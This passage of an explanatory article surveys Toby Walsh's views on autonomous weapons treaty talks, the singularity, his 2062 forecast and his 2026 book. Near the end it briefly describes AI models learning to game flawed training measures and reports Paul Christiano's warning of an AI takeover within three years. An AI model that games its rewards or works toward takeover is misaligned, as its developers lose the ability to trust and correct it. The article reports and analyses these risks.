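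Supporters then disagreed about how quickly to negotiate. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) adds that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant to accept a binding agreement at all, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, The New Indian Express, 2026).

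The CCW's review conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, traces the changes to the text in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At the start of the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By Friday night, the supporters had given up the word "protocol", and then any promise that part of the result would be binding. At about 2 a.m., the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

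The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, was more hopeful. He told AFP, in the report The New Indian Express carried, that the next two years should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which are legal but can be regulated. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. Both descriptions are accurate, because states now have a formal task and a deadline, which they did not have before, but any one of them can still block the outcome. The mandate also doesn't guarantee a requirement of meaningful human control.

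### The Pentagon's new command

Nine days after the Geneva decision, the officials setting up a US Autonomous Warfare Command issued a memo on their schedule. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that they want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October 2027, about a year before the drafting period in Geneva ends. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

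The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. Congress may approve less.

The command's name does not prove that its drones will choose whom to kill, because the memo describes its business as "unmanned capabilities", which include remotely piloted aircraft and boats. But the memo also discusses building them cheaply and in large numbers, and a force that large would face the pilot shortage that makes full autonomy attractive. In this respect, the Pentagon's plans fit what Walsh and his co-signatories predicted in 2015.

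The campaign has therefore persuaded most governments, but not the ones building the weapons. Guterres asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and that deadline will pass without one. Supporters could still negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Løvold argues that they now have to. The United States and Russia would almost certainly not join, just as they did not join those two treaties. The new treaty would then depend almost entirely on the stigma Walsh expects a ban to create.

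## How soon does Walsh expect machines to outsmart people?

Since at least 2016, Walsh has expected machines to outsmart people around the middle of this century. However, he doubts the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself in a runaway process. In his 2026 book, *God AI*, he takes the dangers of superintelligence much more seriously than in his earlier work, but there is little evidence that he now expects it sooner.

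### The 2016 case against a runaway

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, between 2046 and 2056. He argued against an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, and so on. Walsh defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially.

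Someone who doubts that a singularity will happen can still expect human-level or superhuman AI, because engineers might build it through decades of ordinary work. As Walsh put it, "We might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves." In a direct reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy acknowledges that Walsh does not deny superhuman AI. He accepts that a singularity may not happen but leans towards thinking it will.

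One of Walsh's six arguments is that speed is different from intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But speed matters a great deal once a machine can already do the work. A scientist who thought a thousand times faster would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person.

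Walsh also denies that human intelligence is a special tipping point. He sees it as a range on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and he asks whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest one. Believers in a singularity can give the good answer that people currently do AI research, so a machine that matched AI researchers could help improve machines, whatever its other abilities. Walsh replies that this assumes people are clever enough to build such a machine, but his own forecast of superhuman AI assumes nearly the same thing. That leaves his other reply, that even a superhuman machine might not be able to start runaway self-improvement.

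Another argument, which Walsh considers one of his strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped them improve deep learning, the method behind them; people had made those improvements. People also find it easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners in general, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century.

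### If each gain is half the last

Improvements may also get harder to find. Suppose a system starts at level 1, its first redesign adds 1/2, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its level is then:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

Each redesign covers half the remaining distance to 2, so the total never exceeds 2. Walsh uses this case to show that a machine could improve itself forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent.

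The result depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, with *r* below 1, the ceiling is 1 + *g*/(1 − *r*). The table compares four possibilities, all with a first gain of 1/2.

| Size of each later gain | Level after 10 redesigns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain | 1.999 | Never exceeds 2 |
| 90% of the previous gain | 4.3 | Never exceeds 6 |
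| Always 1/2 | 6 | Steady growth, no ceiling |
| Half the current level | 57.7 | Exponential growth, no ceiling |

Only the last row is a singularity in Walsh's sense. Shrinking gains do not always create a ceiling. If the redesigns added 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the system would eventually pass any level, although it would need more than 12,000 redesigns to reach 10.

The sum also adds up gains per redesign, not per year. Suppose every gain is 1/2, the first redesign takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of redesigns fits within two years, and the level can rise without limit in that time. In practice, redesigns couldn't keep getting faster like this, because running experiments and making chips takes time. Still, whether AI shortens the research cycle matters as much as whether the gains shrink.

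A ceiling also doesn't necessarily make a system safe or unimpressive. Nobody has a scale on which "twice as intelligent" has a clear meaning, and a machine twice as capable as the best scientist might well count as superintelligent. Walsh's example proves that self-improvement need not increase intelligence without limit. His argument that real gains would shrink is weaker, because it rests mainly on the history of AI up to 2016, in which easy early progress in a field was often followed by a long struggle.

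### Limits on thinking and computing

Walsh's other two arguments are that physical laws constrain any thinking machine and that intelligence may have further limits of its own. He compares these to Dunbar's number, the estimate that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. But he accepts that the physical limits for electronic machines are probably much higher than those for brains, and that human intelligence need not be close to any limit. We can therefore infer very little from these arguments about how far machine intelligence could exceed ours.

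His argument from computational complexity is more precise. If a program needs 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem with *n* parts, doubling the computer's speed lets it handle only one more part in the same time. For some problems, the number of steps grows even faster. Others, such as deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, are undecidable, which means no program can solve every case.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is a standard form of the satisfiability problem, which Walsh studies. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The refutation does little to weaken Walsh's argument, in which he never mentions the hypothesis. Undecidable problems are still undecidable, and some problems still need more than exponential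 time.

The main problem with the argument is that people face the same limits. To outsmart us, a machine only has to do better than we do on problems that matter, without solving the impossible ones. Walsh partly concedes this, noting that much of complexity theory is about worst cases and that AI often relies on shortcuts that work well in practice.

### Where the year 2062 comes from

The title of Walsh's 2018 book comes from a survey he ran in January and February 2017 and reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). He mainly asked which of 70 occupations automation would threaten. His last question was when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a computer that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

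He questioned 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists. For comparison, he invited readers of *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics, to take part, and 548 did. Their median answers were:

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of *The Conversation* | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

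In *How will artificial intelligence shape our future?*, a podcast from BETA, the Australian Government's behavioural economics team, Walsh said that 2062 was the median estimate of 300 experts, 8% of whom had answered "never". None of the medians above is 2062. He probably pooled the AI and robotics experts, whose separate medians fall on either side of that year.

The date is much less precise than it looks. Respondents chose from a short list of years with no option between 2050 and 2075, and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the options. The experts' halfway point could therefore be anywhere in that 25-year gap. They were also very unsure, since the AI experts' 10% and 90% dates are 74 years apart.

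Survey results also depend on who answers. An earlier survey of 170 people by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, and Walsh suspected that such people expect AGI early. His own sample may lean towards later dates, because specialists who struggle with one narrow problem see the obstacles most clearly, but neither kind of expertise makes somebody a good forecaster.

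Walsh's paper also reports a 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, in which 80 fellows of the main American AI association said when they expected superintelligence. None expected it within ten years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years and 25% said it would never happen. Walsh's forecast of 30 or 40 years was therefore close to mainstream opinion.

Walsh concluded from the survey that the public might need to lower its expectations, and he listed understanding natural language among the fundamental challenges for AI. ChatGPT appeared less than six years later, and the readers' median of 2039 now looks at least as sensible as the experts' dates.

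### From the radio interview to early 2026

The ABC's description of the 2022 interview does not mention superintelligence. Less than a year later, Walsh told O'Brien that AI had "a huge great distance to go" because chatbots say what is probable and have no idea what is true, according to Griffith University's transcript. ChatGPT had already been released by then, so he was probably at least as sceptical in June 2022.

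Walsh said that machines can copy what other machines have learned. Every Tesla can learn from one car's encounter with a runaway shopping trolley, whereas each person has to learn German for themselves. He expected people to be surprised by how quickly machines learn.

The Future of Life Institute, which had worked with Walsh on the 2015 weapons letter, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. When O'Brien mentioned Elon Musk's support for a pause, Walsh said Musk was unsuited to run Twitter and took no position on the pause. Startup Daily did not name Walsh among the Australians who signed the call, but its list was incomplete.

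Two later statements were more explicit about the danger. The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. It is unclear whether Walsh signed either statement or the pause letter. His signature would reveal little about his timeline, since someone who expected superintelligence in 2062 could reasonably have signed all three.

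At a 2025 forum, the chair asked Walsh what life would be like in 20 years. He predicted self-driving cars and a transformation of genetics and medicine, and worried that people would no longer be able to tell what was true (Durrant-Whyte, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Panel Session 5*). His predictions did not include superintelligence. He thought the AI investment bubble might burst in two or three years but leave useful infrastructure behind, as America's railway boom had. He was less dismissive of chatbots than in 2023, and told a sceptical colleague that most of their failings are human failings too.

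Early in 2026 he was still focusing on more immediate problems. UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) reports that he told the National Press Club in February that Australia was ready for neither the opportunities nor the harms of AI. Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* describes his anger about AI-enabled scams, the copying of creative work to train models, and the possible effects of chatbots on mental health.

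### *God AI* and King Midas

Walsh's *God AI*, published in September 2026, has separate chapters on superintelligence, the singularity, existential risk and extinction by AI, followed by one on limits. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. His emphasis has changed greatly since 2016, when he concluded that, without a singularity, AI might affect society less dramatically than either optimists or pessimists predicted.

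In a review for The Point, Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, writes that the book offers several reasons why superintelligence may be out of reach. One is an analogy with bees, which are intelligent in their way, but which nobody expects to create something cleverer than a bee. On the other side, Walsh points out that the brain is three pounds of wrinkled fat that uses about as much energy as a dim light bulb. If the brain can think, silicon might too. The second argument is better because people, unlike bees, already build machines that beat them at particular tasks.

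According to Browne, Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI "probably within this lifetime". The wording is Browne's and is vague. Someone who is 30 now would be 66 in 2062, so the phrase fits Walsh's 2016 forecast and his survey as well as a much earlier date.

Browne liked the book overall but thought its longest chapter, on existential risk, was the weakest. Browne objected that it covers remote threats that could kill everybody, such as cobalt bombs, and neglects wars and famines that could kill millions or billions. This is partly a complaint about the subject, since the chapter is about extinction. Browne's second main criticism was of Walsh's attempt to link fear of extinction by AI to a set of ideologies popular among "white male geeks". Browne asked why their fears should be wrong if Walsh's are credible, which is hard to answer because who holds a view doesn't affect whether it is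 true.

*AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), a Live Science excerpt from the book, is about badly stated goals. In the Greek myth, Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, then finds that this includes his food. An advanced AI might similarly carry out a poorly considered instruction with disastrous results. A system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list, for example, could do so by deleting patients' names. Walsh had made a related point on the BETA podcast, where he called computers "frustratingly literal devices".

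Current chatbots are less literal than that. They usually infer what a person wants from a clumsy request, and would recognise that a hospital wants to treat its patients. The problem now arises mostly in training, when developers reward a model for scoring well on some measure of good behaviour. If the measure is flawed, the model may learn to score well in ways its developers never wanted. This can happen without a singularity, although a more capable system could do more damage. The same is true of autonomous weapons, which Walsh considers dangerous even without superintelligence.

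### When AI does AI research

Walsh told the German news network RND in August 2026 that AI now helps him review scientific literature and prove results in his own research (Walsroder Zeitung, *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*). He said scientists who do not use it will fall behind, like an astronomer who ignores the largest telescope. The comparison omits that AI, unlike a telescope, could help design its successor, which is what makes a runaway conceivable.

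AI agents do help to develop the next AI. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models.

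These figures seriously weaken Walsh's argument that skill at a task does not bring the ability to improve AI. In 2016 he correctly wrote that people had made every improvement in deep learning themselves, but AI now does part of that work.

These gains do not yet amount to a runaway. If AI did 46% of the work in a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 54% of the original time, making it about 1.9 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, the project would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. The effect stays modest until people have very little left to do, and then it grows abruptly. OpenAI's actual figures cover only tasks that its staff chose to hand over, and two measurements are too few to show whether the gains are shrinking.

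Walsh also appeared before the Australian parliament's joint committee on AI on 21 October. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes a quarrel between Walsh and the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam. Walsh had written in *The Guardian* that the committee should have asked Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, harder questions, and Duniam demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied any. The quarrel was about how to scrutinise AI companies, not when Walsh expects superintelligence.

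### Three years or a lifetime

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is far more alarmed. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that he told a Toronto audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry, a form of the King Midas problem, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

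Christiano and Walsh do not flatly contradict each other, because a high risk can still be well below even odds, and a takeover might not need the exponential growth that Walsh doubts. But their timelines call for very different preparation. If superintelligence is decades away, a government can pass a law, see how it works and amend it. Christiano's three years is the maximum length of one Australian federal parliament. OpenAI's figures make mid-century look late for AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but they are far from establishing Christiano's timeline.

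*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. That plan would be much easier to carry out if Walsh is right and progress stays gradual, because people would have time to check each step.
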